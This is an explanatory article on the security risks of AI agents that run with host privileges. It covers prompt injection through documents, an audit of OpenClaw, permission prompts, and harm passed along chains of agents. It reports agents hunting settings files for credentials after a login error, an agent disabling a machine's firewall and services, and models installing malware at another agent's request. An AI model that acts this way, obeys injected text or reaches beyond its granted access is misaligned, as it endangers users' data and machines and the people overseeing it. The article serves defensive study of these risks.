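# AI agents with host privileges as a security threat

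## What an agent is and how it acts on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can act, see the result and act again. On its own, a language model only generates text that continues the text it receives. The program around it, called the agent framework (or "harness"), turns some of that text into actions on a computer, such as opening a file or running a command. The computer where the actions take effect is the host. The agent's host privileges are whatever the host's operating system lets the agent's process do, from the rights of one ordinary user up to full control of the machine.

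Most of the well-known agents began as programming tools, but little in their design limits them to programming. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs in the command line, the text window where people type instructions to a computer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as a coding assistant that can help with "anything you can do from the command line". This breadth creates the security concern, because software that can do whatever its user can do can also cause any harm its user could, and its next action depends on text, some of which strangers may have written. Some people compare such agents to malware, which is software made to carry out unauthorized and harmful actions. Judging the comparison requires knowing how the loop works and what a computer checks before it lets a program act.

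### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The framework first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive, from the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, and descriptions of the available tools. It sends this prompt to the model, which responds with either a final answer or a tool call, a request that the framework carry out a particular action. The framework, not the model, performs the action on the host. It then appends the output to the prompt as text and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until a response contains no tool call.

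Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to find last month's invoices and summarize them. The work might go like this:

1. The model requests a list of what is in the bookkeeper's documents folder. The framework returns the names, among them a folder called "Invoices".
2. The model requests the names and dates of the files in that folder. Four of them date from last month.
3. The model requests the text of all four. Three come back in full, for $420, $1,150 and $86. The fourth comes back as an error, because the file belongs to a colleague and the bookkeeper has no right to read it.
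4. The model requests a new file with a short table of the three invoices and their total, $1,656. The framework writes the file and returns a confirmation.
5. The model responds with a message and no tool call: the summary is ready, and one invoice would not open. The loop ends.

Nobody programmed this sequence in advance. The second request used a folder name from the first one's result, and each later request also depended on earlier results. This is called "chaining", a word also used for arrangements in which one agent's output feeds another. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a similar session in which Claude repairs a faulty program. It runs the tests, reads the relevant files, makes an edit, tests again and then reports. Harder tasks can chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin mentions hundreds. Developers can cap the number of passes or the money spent. Without a cap, the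 loop runs until the model stops requesting tools.

An agent's owner can configure the framework to refuse tool calls. A refusal goes back to the model as text, like any other result, and according to Anthropic the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. This matters for security because a blocked action does not necessarily stop the agent.

The other is memory. Codex sends the conversation so far with every query, and the model has only that text and its training to work from. The text has a maximum length, called the context window. When a long session approaches the limit, the framework replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If a bookkeeper starts by telling the agent to leave the archive folder alone, the text sent to the model a few hours later may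 no longer include that instruction.

### What the operating system enforces

The error in the bookkeeper's third step came from the operating system, the software that shares a machine's processor, memory, files and network connections among running programs. Each running program is called a process. According to Rutgers University's course notes on access control, a process cannot read the disk or send anything over the network directly, and has to make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks the request first. The hardware also keeps each process out of the others' memory. Early personal computers lacked these protections, and under MS-DOS one misbehaving application could crash the whole machine.

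The kernel mainly checks identity. Reiher's *Access Control*, a chapter of an operating systems textbook, describes how a request to open a file is handled. The operating system looks up which user owns the process, then checks the file's list of who may do what with it. If the user isn't on the list, or the entry allows only reading and the process is trying to write, the process gets an error. Many systems still use a very compact list that the designers of Unix devised when storage was expensive. It has nine yes-or-no entries: permission to read, write and execute, for the file's owner, for one group of users, and for everybody else.

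By default, a program runs with the permissions of the user who launched it, which the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* calls delegation. A new process also inherits copies of its parent's user and group identifiers, as the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* specifies. If the bookkeeper starts the agent framework in the ordinary way, the framework runs as the bookkeeper, and so does every command it launches. An ordinary file-permission check therefore has the same result whether the model requested a deletion or the bookkeeper typed it.

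This is an old limitation that agents expose. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Access Control* points out that Unix permission lists name users, not programs, so there is no straightforward way to let Alice change the accounts only through the accounting software. Phones handle this better. Android treats apps from different companies as different users and protects their data from each other.

On traditional Unix systems, one account, the administrator's, passes every access check. This account is called root, and in Anderson's words it "can do what it likes", including becoming any other user. An intruder who gains administrator rights can also delete the evidence of the intrusion, so careful organizations send their logs to a separate machine.

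File permissions apply only on the host. Other systems rely on credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove an identity. A service generally cannot tell who is presenting a valid credential, and the Rutgers notes illustrate the consequences with the 2019 breach of the American bank Capital One. A former Amazon engineer exploited a misconfigured firewall to obtain the temporary credentials it used in Amazon's cloud. She then presented those credentials from her own computers and copied data on about 106 million credit card applicants. The access check worked as designed, because the credentials were valid. Any process that may read a file, including an agent, can obtain a credential stored in it.

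The firewall had acted as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy, an operating system designer, described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to put its output there, and the compiler overwrote the file.

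To give a program less than its user's full rights, people run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what it can reach. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a controlled environment that restricts an untrusted application to an essential set of permissions and usually keeps it away from the file system or the network. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code separately limits which directories the agent may use and which servers it may contact. Sandboxes vary in how much they cover. Bolin notes that the one in Codex applies only to the command-running tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that users add from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

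All of these mechanisms rest on least privilege, the rule that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the rule in 1975. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. NIST's current *least privilege* entry explicitly covers processes acting on behalf of users, which fairly describes an agent.

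The rule is hard to apply to an agent because "the privileges that the job requires" change from one request to the next. The invoice task needs permission to read one folder and write one file, and someone could set that up. But the bookkeeper will want something different from the same agent tomorrow, and the agent is useful largely because nobody has to specify each job beforehand. The easy answer is to give the agent all the user's privileges. Programmers took the same shortcut long before agents existed. Anderson complains that they design code to require far more privilege than it should have, because the proper tools are too fiddly and they are in a hurry.

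### Why a document can redirect an agent

The bookkeeper's agent reads text that other people wrote, such as invoices from suppliers. A dishonest supplier could add a sentence to an invoice, perhaps in white letters on a white page, meant for the model that reads the file. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, its next tool call does what the supplier wants. This is an example of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that a model reads and the model treats the text as an instruction.

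David C gives the most useful short account of the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the surname, so the database cannot interpret the surname as a command.

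Language models offer no equivalent separation. The user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of the invoice all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process), from which it predicts what comes next. Frameworks do label the text. Codex, for example, marks each item in a prompt with a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, and ranks system and developer text above the user's. Training can teach a model to respect these labels most of the time, but they are still input to its prediction, not a check like the file permissions that the kernel enforces regardless of what the text says.

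David C reviews the defenses researchers are trying, including detecting injected text, training models to prioritize real instructions, and marking which parts of a prompt are data. He argues that they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. They can make attacks harder, and he recommends some of them for that reason, but he concludes that prompt injection may well never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. This is a judgment about how current models work, not a proof, but anyone giving an agent access to a computer today has to plan as if it is correct.

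The article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but with a language model some risk remains after every fix. How much that risk matters depends on what the model can do. In one of the article's examples, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line telling the model to approve the application. The worst result is an undeserved interview. Once a model can call tools, designers should assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to those tools, so security depends on limiting the agent's privileges.

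### Who directs the agent

Prompt injection is one of several ways an agent can end up taking unauthorized actions on a computer. These ways differ in who, if anyone, is steering the agent toward harm.

An outsider may hijack someone else's agent, as the dishonest supplier does. The supplier needs no account or password on the bookkeeper's machine, because the agent already runs with the bookkeeper's rights. Getting the model to read the supplier's text may be enough. In this case, the owner is on the defenders' side, and any restriction the owner has placed on the agent also restricts the supplier.

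An attacker may instead run the agent. The agent's goal is then hostile from the first prompt, and the attacker chooses the framework and its limits and has nobody to trick except perhaps the model's developer. But the attacker has no right to act on the victim's machine, so the agent has to break in much as a human intruder would. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such agents, argues that they sharply reduce the time, expertise and money an attack requires.

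There may also be no attacker. After the error on the fourth invoice, the bookkeeper's agent could have searched for another way in, found the colleague's password in a shared file, and used it to open the document. The bookkeeper had asked only for a summary, and the files the agent read contained no injected text for a filter to remove. The access check would not have helped either, since the password was valid.

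## What host privileges give an agent

An agent's host privileges determine which files the operating system lets its process read, change or delete, which programs it may start, and which network connections it may open. The damage the agent can do on a computer depends largely on these privileges, regardless of who, if anyone, is directing it.

Access to an online account differs from host privileges. If the bookkeeper links an email account to an agent that runs on its maker's servers, the email provider decides what the agent may do with the mail, and the bookkeeper can cancel the link on the provider's website. The agent may have no rights on the bookkeeper's own computer. A chatbot that receives an uploaded invoice has even less access, because it gets a copy of one file and can't alter the original or open other files on the computer. An agent with host privileges may be able to do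 both, and it may also come across the email password.

### From read-only to administrator

Codex has three standard settings, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* page lists as read-only, write access to a workspace (usually one project folder), and full access. The operating system's administrator account ranks above all of them. Products vary in the details, but this is roughly what each level puts within an agent's reach:

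| Level | Documents | Stored credentials | Installed programs | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Can read them, can't change them | Can read any that no rule blocks | Needs approval to run them | Needs approval |
| One folder | Can read widely, can change what is in the folder | Can read any that no rule blocks | Can run routine ones within the same limits | Often off by default |
| The user's full rights | Can read, change and delete whatever the user can | Can read and use most of the user's | Can run whatever the user can, and add more | Open |
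| Administrator | Can do the same to everyone's | Can read everyone's, unless encrypted | Can replace or remove any, including security software | Open, and can change the firewall |

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing files but not from disclosing their contents. Whatever the agent reads goes into the prompt, which most agents send to a model on another company's servers.

The one-folder level is also less strict than it sounds, because the folder usually limits only where the agent can write. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer by default, according to Anthropic. Codex's one-folder mode keeps the network off unless the user turns it on, according to OpenAI. This partly offsets the risk of broad read access, because a command that reads a password then has no direct way to send it anywhere.

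Without the sandbox, only a permission prompt keeps Claude Code within its folder, and Anthropic warns that a command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* tells staff and students that if no file restrictions are configured, the agent can reach protected university data and authentication keys on their computers.

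Even without administrator rights, an agent with the user's full rights on a personal computer can reach nearly everything the owner would mind losing, because the documents, photos and saved logins all belong to the owner's account. Administrator rights matter more on shared machines, and they let an agent's mistakes do more damage. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked for a basic security check and, with no attacker involved, changed the firewall and stopped services until the machine was inaccessible. Changing a firewall normally requires administrator rights, so an agent running as an ordinary user would probably have got an error instead.

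### Why a local agent differs from a software library

The agent in that case was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant by Peter Steinberger and other contributors. Its owner installs it on a computer and sends it requests through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The 2026 paper *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* analyzes its central program, the gateway, which runs the agent's loop on the host. On Linux and macOS the gateway runs as a background service, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, so the agent can act when nobody is at the keyboard.

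OpenClaw spread very quickly. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a report that OpenClaw overtook React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, as the most-starred software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts local agents with software libraries. A developer builds a library into their own program and decides what rights the finished program needs. A local agent is a complete program that already contains the loop, the tools and the connections to the host, and it runs for long periods with all the rights of the user who launched it.

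The agent has separate parts that assemble the prompt, interpret the model's reply, load add-ons, write to memory, check permissions and run commands. Zhang and colleagues point out that these parts all have the same host privileges. The code that handles a stranger's email therefore has as much power over the machine as the code that runs commands, and nothing inside the agent stops a fault in either from spreading. Modern web browsers, by contrast, handle pages from strangers in separate processes with few privileges.

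An agent can be unsafe even if its model behaves well. The code that interprets the model's reply can drop a refusal, and an add-on's setup code can run before the permission check. OpenClaw's plugins run inside the gateway's process, and OpenClaw tells users to treat them as trusted code.

### The audit of OpenClaw's code

Zhang and colleagues at the University at Buffalo carried out what they believe is the first systematic audit of a local agent's source code. They examined only OpenClaw and mention two similar agents, Nanobot and PicoClaw, as examples.

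The researchers worked mainly from flaws that were already public. The OpenClaw project published 602 security advisories between January 31 and May 15, 2026, nearly six a day. For 446 of these, the researchers could recover usable code from just before the fix. The advisories list 12 of the 446 flaws as critical, 134 as high, 250 as medium and 50 as low severity.

The largest group was 77 authorization bypasses, which let someone make the program do things they had no right to request. Another 31 flaws let a file path lead outside its intended folder, 30 let outside text become part of a command, and 20 let outsiders influence which network addresses the program contacted. In all, the flaws fell into 84 standard classes. Ordinary software has bugs like these too, but Zhang and colleagues argue that they matter more in an agent because the faulty code already has access to the user's files,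 credentials and command line.

The researchers then tested whether automatic code scanners could catch such flaws. They wrote agent-specific rules based on the 229 flaws disclosed before April 1 and tried them on the 217 disclosed later. Two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, caught 21.7% and 13.8% of the later flaws with their standard rules, and 66.8% and 75.1% with the new rules added. But the scoring was generous, because a scanner got credit for flagging anything in a file that the repair changed, even if it flagged the wrong line.

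The new rules were much less useful on current code. On the June 5 version of OpenClaw, the two scanners raised 3,473 and 3,756 alarms. A single reviewer checked 25 from each and judged three of each 25 correct, or 12%. The reviewer counted an alarm as correct if the code matched the pattern in the rule, whether or not anyone could exploit it. So the audit is not evidence that OpenClaw had hundreds of undiscovered holes in June, but a sample of 50 alarms is too small to rule that out.

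Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied one program and could count only disclosed flaws. Their benchmark contains no flawless code for comparison, so it can't measure false alarms. Their check of current code was small and had one reviewer. Rules like theirs are also weak at detecting flaws that depend on what the developer intended, such as a missing entry in a list of forbidden addresses. Their categories may not fit agents built differently. The researchers expect many of the rules to work on other local agents, which is plausible but untested.

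The figure of 446 is a poor guide to how unsafe OpenClaw is compared with its rivals, because more people look for bugs in a famous project. It also leaves out most of the problem described in the previous section. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists prompt injection among the findings that the project closes without action, unless the attacker also gets around a policy, a login check or a sandbox. So if an agent follows the instructions in a malicious email, using rights its owner gave it, the project may not count that as a flaw.

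Other researchers have also had difficulty telling defects from design. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports an automatic scan of OpenClaw that produced 680 findings. It classes 90% of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw gives extensions broad privileges on purpose. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) studied complaints instead of code. It drew 342 reports of concrete security concerns from more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues, and identified 521 instances of 59 types of weakness in them. Access-control failures and exposure of sensitive data were among the most common. The paper notes that these are reports, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

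### Approval prompts and why people turn them off

Many agents can ask a person for approval before they act. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it changes a file or runs a command, except for some read-only commands. These prompts let the user stop an action that the operating system would permit. Turning them off removes that chance but doesn't change the agent's host privileges.

Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Users also seem to become more permissive with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier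 Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that share rose as they used it more. Anthropic notes that rules explicitly forbidding an action still apply when prompts are bypassed.

Users give agents host privileges mainly for convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a user who must approve every change can't start a large task and walk away. A sandbox can replace many of the approval prompts, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability needs configuring and that a task requiring the network or the host breaks the isolation.

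Permission prompts may not protect people much. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Most of the prompts concern harmless commands, so this doesn't prove carelessness, and users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did a coding task without knowing which of their actions mattered. At one point the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which fits the idea that people stop reading. The testers were working in a special test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so people may do better on their own machines.

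Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user didn't authorize. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. These are Anthropic's own figures for a product it was promoting. Its earlier engineering report gives a worse result, with the reviewing model missing 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The engineers recommend auto mode over having no prompts at all, but not as a substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

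OpenClaw runs commands on the host without approval prompts by default. Its developers call this "intentional UX" (user experience) and say it is not in itself a vulnerability. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* adds that sandboxing is also off by default. OpenClaw's *Security* page describes the defaults as "conservative", by which the developers mean that few people can reach the agent. The gateway normally accepts connections only from its own machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. Those settings do little to limit what the agent can do once it accepts a message or opens a web page that contains hostile text.

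### The case for broad access

OpenClaw's defaults follow from its purpose. Its developers describe a personal assistant for one trusted operator, working on a machine the operator controls. The operator already has the right to read the files and run the programs, and wants to delegate some of that work. An assistant that can access only one folder can't find a missing receipt, fix a broken printer driver, or move photos from a phone to a backup disk. The developers warn that no setup is "perfectly secure", and advise users to assume the model can be manipulated and to start with the smallest access that works.

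Companies make a similar argument about how much work gets done. Anthropic cites a team at Adobe whose agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and the robotics company Nuro, whose agents run research experiments overnight. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes. Teams that adopt a new mode early may differ from the rest, so the mode may not account for the whole gain, but fewer interruptions probably helped.

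A word processor usually has its user's full rights too, but an agent with those rights is riskier because its developer can't decide in advance what it will do with them, as a word processor's developer does. A defender of agents could still point out that few people worry about the word processor's rights, which is a fair criticism of desktop security.

How worthwhile it is to give an agent host privileges depends on what is on the machine. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* calls OpenClaw "magical" for individual power users and "terrifying" as a threat to a company. Its analyst could not find enough uses at home to justify giving an AI that much access. OpenAI does not let its own staff give Codex full access. The configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* permits only the read-only and workspace modes, and the company also restricts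 which network destinations Codex can reach.

Use is growing regardless. An economic report from Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Zhang and colleagues cite the security company Bitsight's finding that tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations were exposed on the internet. None of these figures measures how many agents run with their user's full rights, and there seems to be no reliable public total.

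### Few rights and one powerful credential

An agent near the top of the table might run under its own account, with permission to read a single folder but not to change anything. If a forgotten settings file in that folder contains a key that gives administrator rights over the company's cloud servers, the agent can read that key.

This agent still has very low host privileges, because the operating system blocks its access to everything outside the folder. But whoever can read the key can potentially control the servers, much as the Capital One intruder used the firewall's credentials. An estimate of the harm an agent could do therefore has to include its rights on the host, every credential it can read, and what each credential unlocks. The harm also depends on network access. An agent with no connection can't use the key itself, but it can copy the key into its reply, where someone else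 may find it.

An agent can read such a file during routine work. Akhond and colleagues reconstructed one user's report with dummy passwords. The user asks OpenClaw to inspect a project, the agent reads the project's settings, and the secrets end up in its answer. Agents also search for credentials on their own initiative. Anthropic describes one that hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching settings files for other credentials. The engineers classify this as overeager problem-solving without hostile intent.

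Codex's newer permission system can address part of this problem by setting rights file by file. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a user can let the agent work throughout a folder but block it from reading the files that hold secrets. But the user has to know where the secrets are, and the key in this example was in a file that everyone had forgotten.

In the reverse case, an agent has its user's full rights on a spare computer that holds no personal files and isn't signed in to any important accounts. OpenClaw suggests a similar setup for assistants shared by a company's employees. By the definition, the agent on the spare computer has far greater host privileges than the one with the forgotten key. It could ruin that computer, but it could do much less harm elsewhere, as long as no other agent passes it a credential.

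## How one agent's findings become another agent's actions

An agent that finds a credential it can't use may pass it to an agent that can. Two agents with limited rights can then do harm that neither could do alone, and someone who checked each agent's rights separately would miss the danger. This harm comes from chaining, which can link the actions of separate agents as well as the steps of a single agent.

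### Forms of chaining

The simplest chain is one agent's successive steps, as in the bookkeeper's invoice task. The steps share one prompt and one set of host privileges, and the framework records which tool returned which text.

Bigger jobs may go to a coordinating agent, often called an orchestrator, which divides the task, writes instructions for specialist workers and combines their results. Each worker runs in its own loop with its own prompt, so the coordinator's instructions may be the only information it has about the job. It may also have different tools and permissions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that commercial programming agents already start workers to handle parts of a task in parallel. If someone shuts down a coordinator, its workers can keep running unless the designers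 have made the shutdown stop them too.

Agents can also work as peers, exchanging messages or reading and writing the same files. A shared file can be enough to mislead the whole group. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies each have a computer and share a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organizing an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The group spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. No attacker was involved, and using models from different companies didn't stop the mistake from spreading.

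Deliberate connections between agents are still uncommon outside programming. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 mostly had several agents but had not built systems to link them. Their agents could still affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code.

### What agents pass on and what gets lost

Agents may pass each other findings, credentials or requests. A finding, such as "the March invoice is overdue", gives the recipient no new rights but influences how it uses the rights it has. A credential gives it new rights, because most services accept a valid password from anyone. A request lets the sender use the recipient's rights. All three usually travel as ordinary text, often in the same message. The text can also include a request to pass it on, which makes it possible for worms to spread through agents' messages.

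Findings can also be more sensitive when combined. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that is allowed to read its user's calendar, location, email and contacts. From these it can infer relationships that none of the sources records and that nobody authorized it to infer.

An agent that receives text from another agent often can't tell where the text originated. Suppose a coordinator reads an invoice that contains a hidden instruction and summarizes it for a worker. The worker receives the summary in the coordinator's words, with no sign that one sentence came from a supplier. If a single agent had done the whole job, its framework could at least have labeled that sentence as file contents.

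The record of who authorized an action also tends to be lost when one agent hands work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a coordinator that gives a worker a partial description of the user's task. The worker then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The service that receives the call can confirm that the credential is valid, but not that the user wanted the action. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, proposes requiring cryptographic evidence at every handoff that traces the agent's authority to a person's permission. According to Surapani and colleagues, few documented systems can reliably trace actions to a person, keep them within what that person delegated and let the person contest them afterwards.

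Even harmless details can get lost when one agent hands a task to another. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot's note to a booking agent is accurate but omits the departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Some systems avoid this by passing the whole original conversation to the next agent, but that also passes on any hidden instruction the conversation contains.

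### Three agents with one right each

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm divides its work among three agents. The filing agent reads the firm's private files, which include invoices from suppliers. The mail agent sends messages to customers and suppliers but doesn't read their replies. The maintenance agent runs commands on the server that takes customers' orders. That server holds none of the private files and can't contact anyone outside the firm.

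| Agent | Can read private files | Can send messages out | Can run commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing agent | Yes | No | No |
| Mail agent | No | Yes | No |
| Maintenance agent | No | No | Yes |
| The three as a chain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The firm has connected the filing agent to the other two for good reasons. It tells the mail agent which invoices to query, and it tells the maintenance agent when a supplier's price has changed. These connections make at least three kinds of harm possible:

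| Harm | Route | Link to remove |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier obtains the payroll | Invoice, filing agent, mail agent, supplier | Filing agent to mail agent |
| A supplier's command runs on the order server | Invoice, filing agent, maintenance agent | Filing agent to maintenance agent |
| The maintenance agent uses a password without permission | Forgotten file, filing agent, maintenance agent | Filing agent to maintenance agent |

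The payroll leak and the supplier's command both start with an instruction hidden in an invoice, so keeping suppliers' text away from the filing agent would stop both. It would not stop the misuse of the password, which can happen without an attacker. The filing agent copies the password into a note along with other details, and the maintenance agent tries it after hitting an error.

Repairs like these can stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose the firm cuts the link between the filing agent and the mail agent, which protects the payroll. A month later, someone connects the maintenance agent to the mail agent to notify customers of outages. The payroll can now leak through the maintenance agent, even though no agent has gained any rights.

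Dividing rights among agents is still a useful defense, but it protects less when agents readily do what other agents ask. If the filing agent follows 20% of hidden instructions and the mail agent carries out half of the resulting requests, 10% of the attacks succeed. If the mail agent carries out 95% of them, 19% succeed, and the extra agent adds almost no protection.

Checking each action separately doesn't help much here. Surapani and colleagues point out that reading a sensitive file and sending an email may each be permitted, so a check has to consider what happened earlier in the chain.

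### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against the combination that exposes the payroll: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can get it to read their text can easily trick it into fetching the data and sending it out.

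Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had found leaks of this kind, including ChatGPT, Slack and several versions of Microsoft's Copilot. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which the data left. They can't do that for users who combine tools from different sources, so Willison advises those users to avoid the combination. This means giving up a lot, because even an assistant that reads and sends someone's email has all three capabilities from the start, since an inbox is private and anyone can write to it.

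No single agent in the firm has the full trifecta. The filing agent has access to the private data and reads untrusted content, while the mail agent can send data outside the firm. An audit that checked each agent separately would therefore find nothing wrong. Willison is mainly concerned with one user's collection of tools, but his argument applies equally to a chain of agents, because it depends only on whether the attacker's text can reach the data and the data can reach the attacker.

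The trifecta is a warning about data theft and doesn't cover the other harms in the example. The supplier's command can damage the order server without any private data leaving the firm. The password can cause harm even if the agent reads no untrusted content and has no way to send data out.

### The confused deputy

The maintenance agent acts as a confused deputy when it runs a supplier's command because the filing agent asked it to. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler that overwrote a billing file in a similar way. The compiler had authority from two sources. Whoever ran it lent it the right to write to their own files, and the operating system let it write to its home directory, where it stored usage statistics and the company kept the billing file. The compiler had no way to specify that it was acting for the user when it wrote the user's output.

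According to Hardy, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler an extra permission. An agent can become unsafe in the same way when its owner connects it to a new tool or another agent.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, reduces the problem to four conditions:

1. The user lacks a certain right.
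2. The deputy has that right.
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. The deputy exercises the right as a result.

The user may be a person or another agent. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to answer. The four conditions hold when the filing agent, as the user, asks the maintenance agent to run a supplier's command.

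But the definition's conditions also hold when the filing agent asks for a routine price change, which is the kind of request the firm connected the two agents to handle. They also hold when a bank clerk makes a transfer for a customer. So the definition is too broad to identify abuse. The supplier's command is an abuse because nobody with the right to authorize it did so, and information about who authorized a command tends to get lost between agents.

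Language models are especially prone to mistaking another agent's message for an approved instruction. Reid and colleagues attribute this to training. The message arrives as a prompt, and developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sends the prompt.

Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks a coordinator to summarize some invoices. A message in the inbox requests a payment. The coordinator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had allowed the coordinator only to read, and the finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The compiler followed fixed rules, so its programmers could have examined every place where it wrote a file, but a model's response depends on everything in its prompt and can vary from one run to the next.

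Hardy's colleagues first tried letting the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to favor capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and give the holder the right to use it. The user hands the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file can't get the compiler to overwrite it just by naming it.

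If the firm applied this approach to its agents, the maintenance agent could act for the filing agent only with rights that the filing agent passed to it. The filing agent has no right to run commands, so the supplier's command would fail. The price change would fail too, unless someone gave the filing agent a capability that only allowed changing prices. It is hard to write such narrow capabilities for every task when the tasks aren't known in advance, and a capability as broad as "send email" would still let an agent send the payroll. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies the approach from the user's request to the final action.

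### An experiment on requests between agents

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that refuse a harmful command will carry it out when another agent requests it. The latest version covers 18 models available by July 2025, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 4, Gemini and Llama. The researchers built simple agents around these models on a virtual machine and tried to get each agent to install malware. An attempt succeeded if the malware ran and connected to a second machine that acted as the attacker's. The full title refers to "complete computer takeover", but the agents ran with an ordinary user's rights, so the malware did not automatically gain administrator control.

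The command reached the agents in three ways. In the direct test, the researchers included it in the text they gave the agent. In the document test, it was hidden in a file that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent question. In the peer test, an agent that could not run commands read the poisoned file and passed the command to another agent that could.

| How the command arrived | Models that ran it at least once | Successful pairings of model and prompt |
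|---|---|---|
| Directly | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 74% |
| In a retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 58% |
| From another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 81% |

The researchers tried six versions of the malicious prompt on each model, with up to three runs of each, and classed a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. The 100% therefore means only that every model complied at least once. The right-hand column, tallied from the paper's detailed results, shows how often the individual prompts worked, and the differences there are smaller at the top end.

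The difference is largest for the models that otherwise ran the command least often. Claude 4 Opus ran it for one of the six prompts when the command came from a document, and for five when it came from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from none to five, and Llama 4 from none to four. In most cases the agents also answered the user's original question correctly, so the user would have seen nothing wrong.

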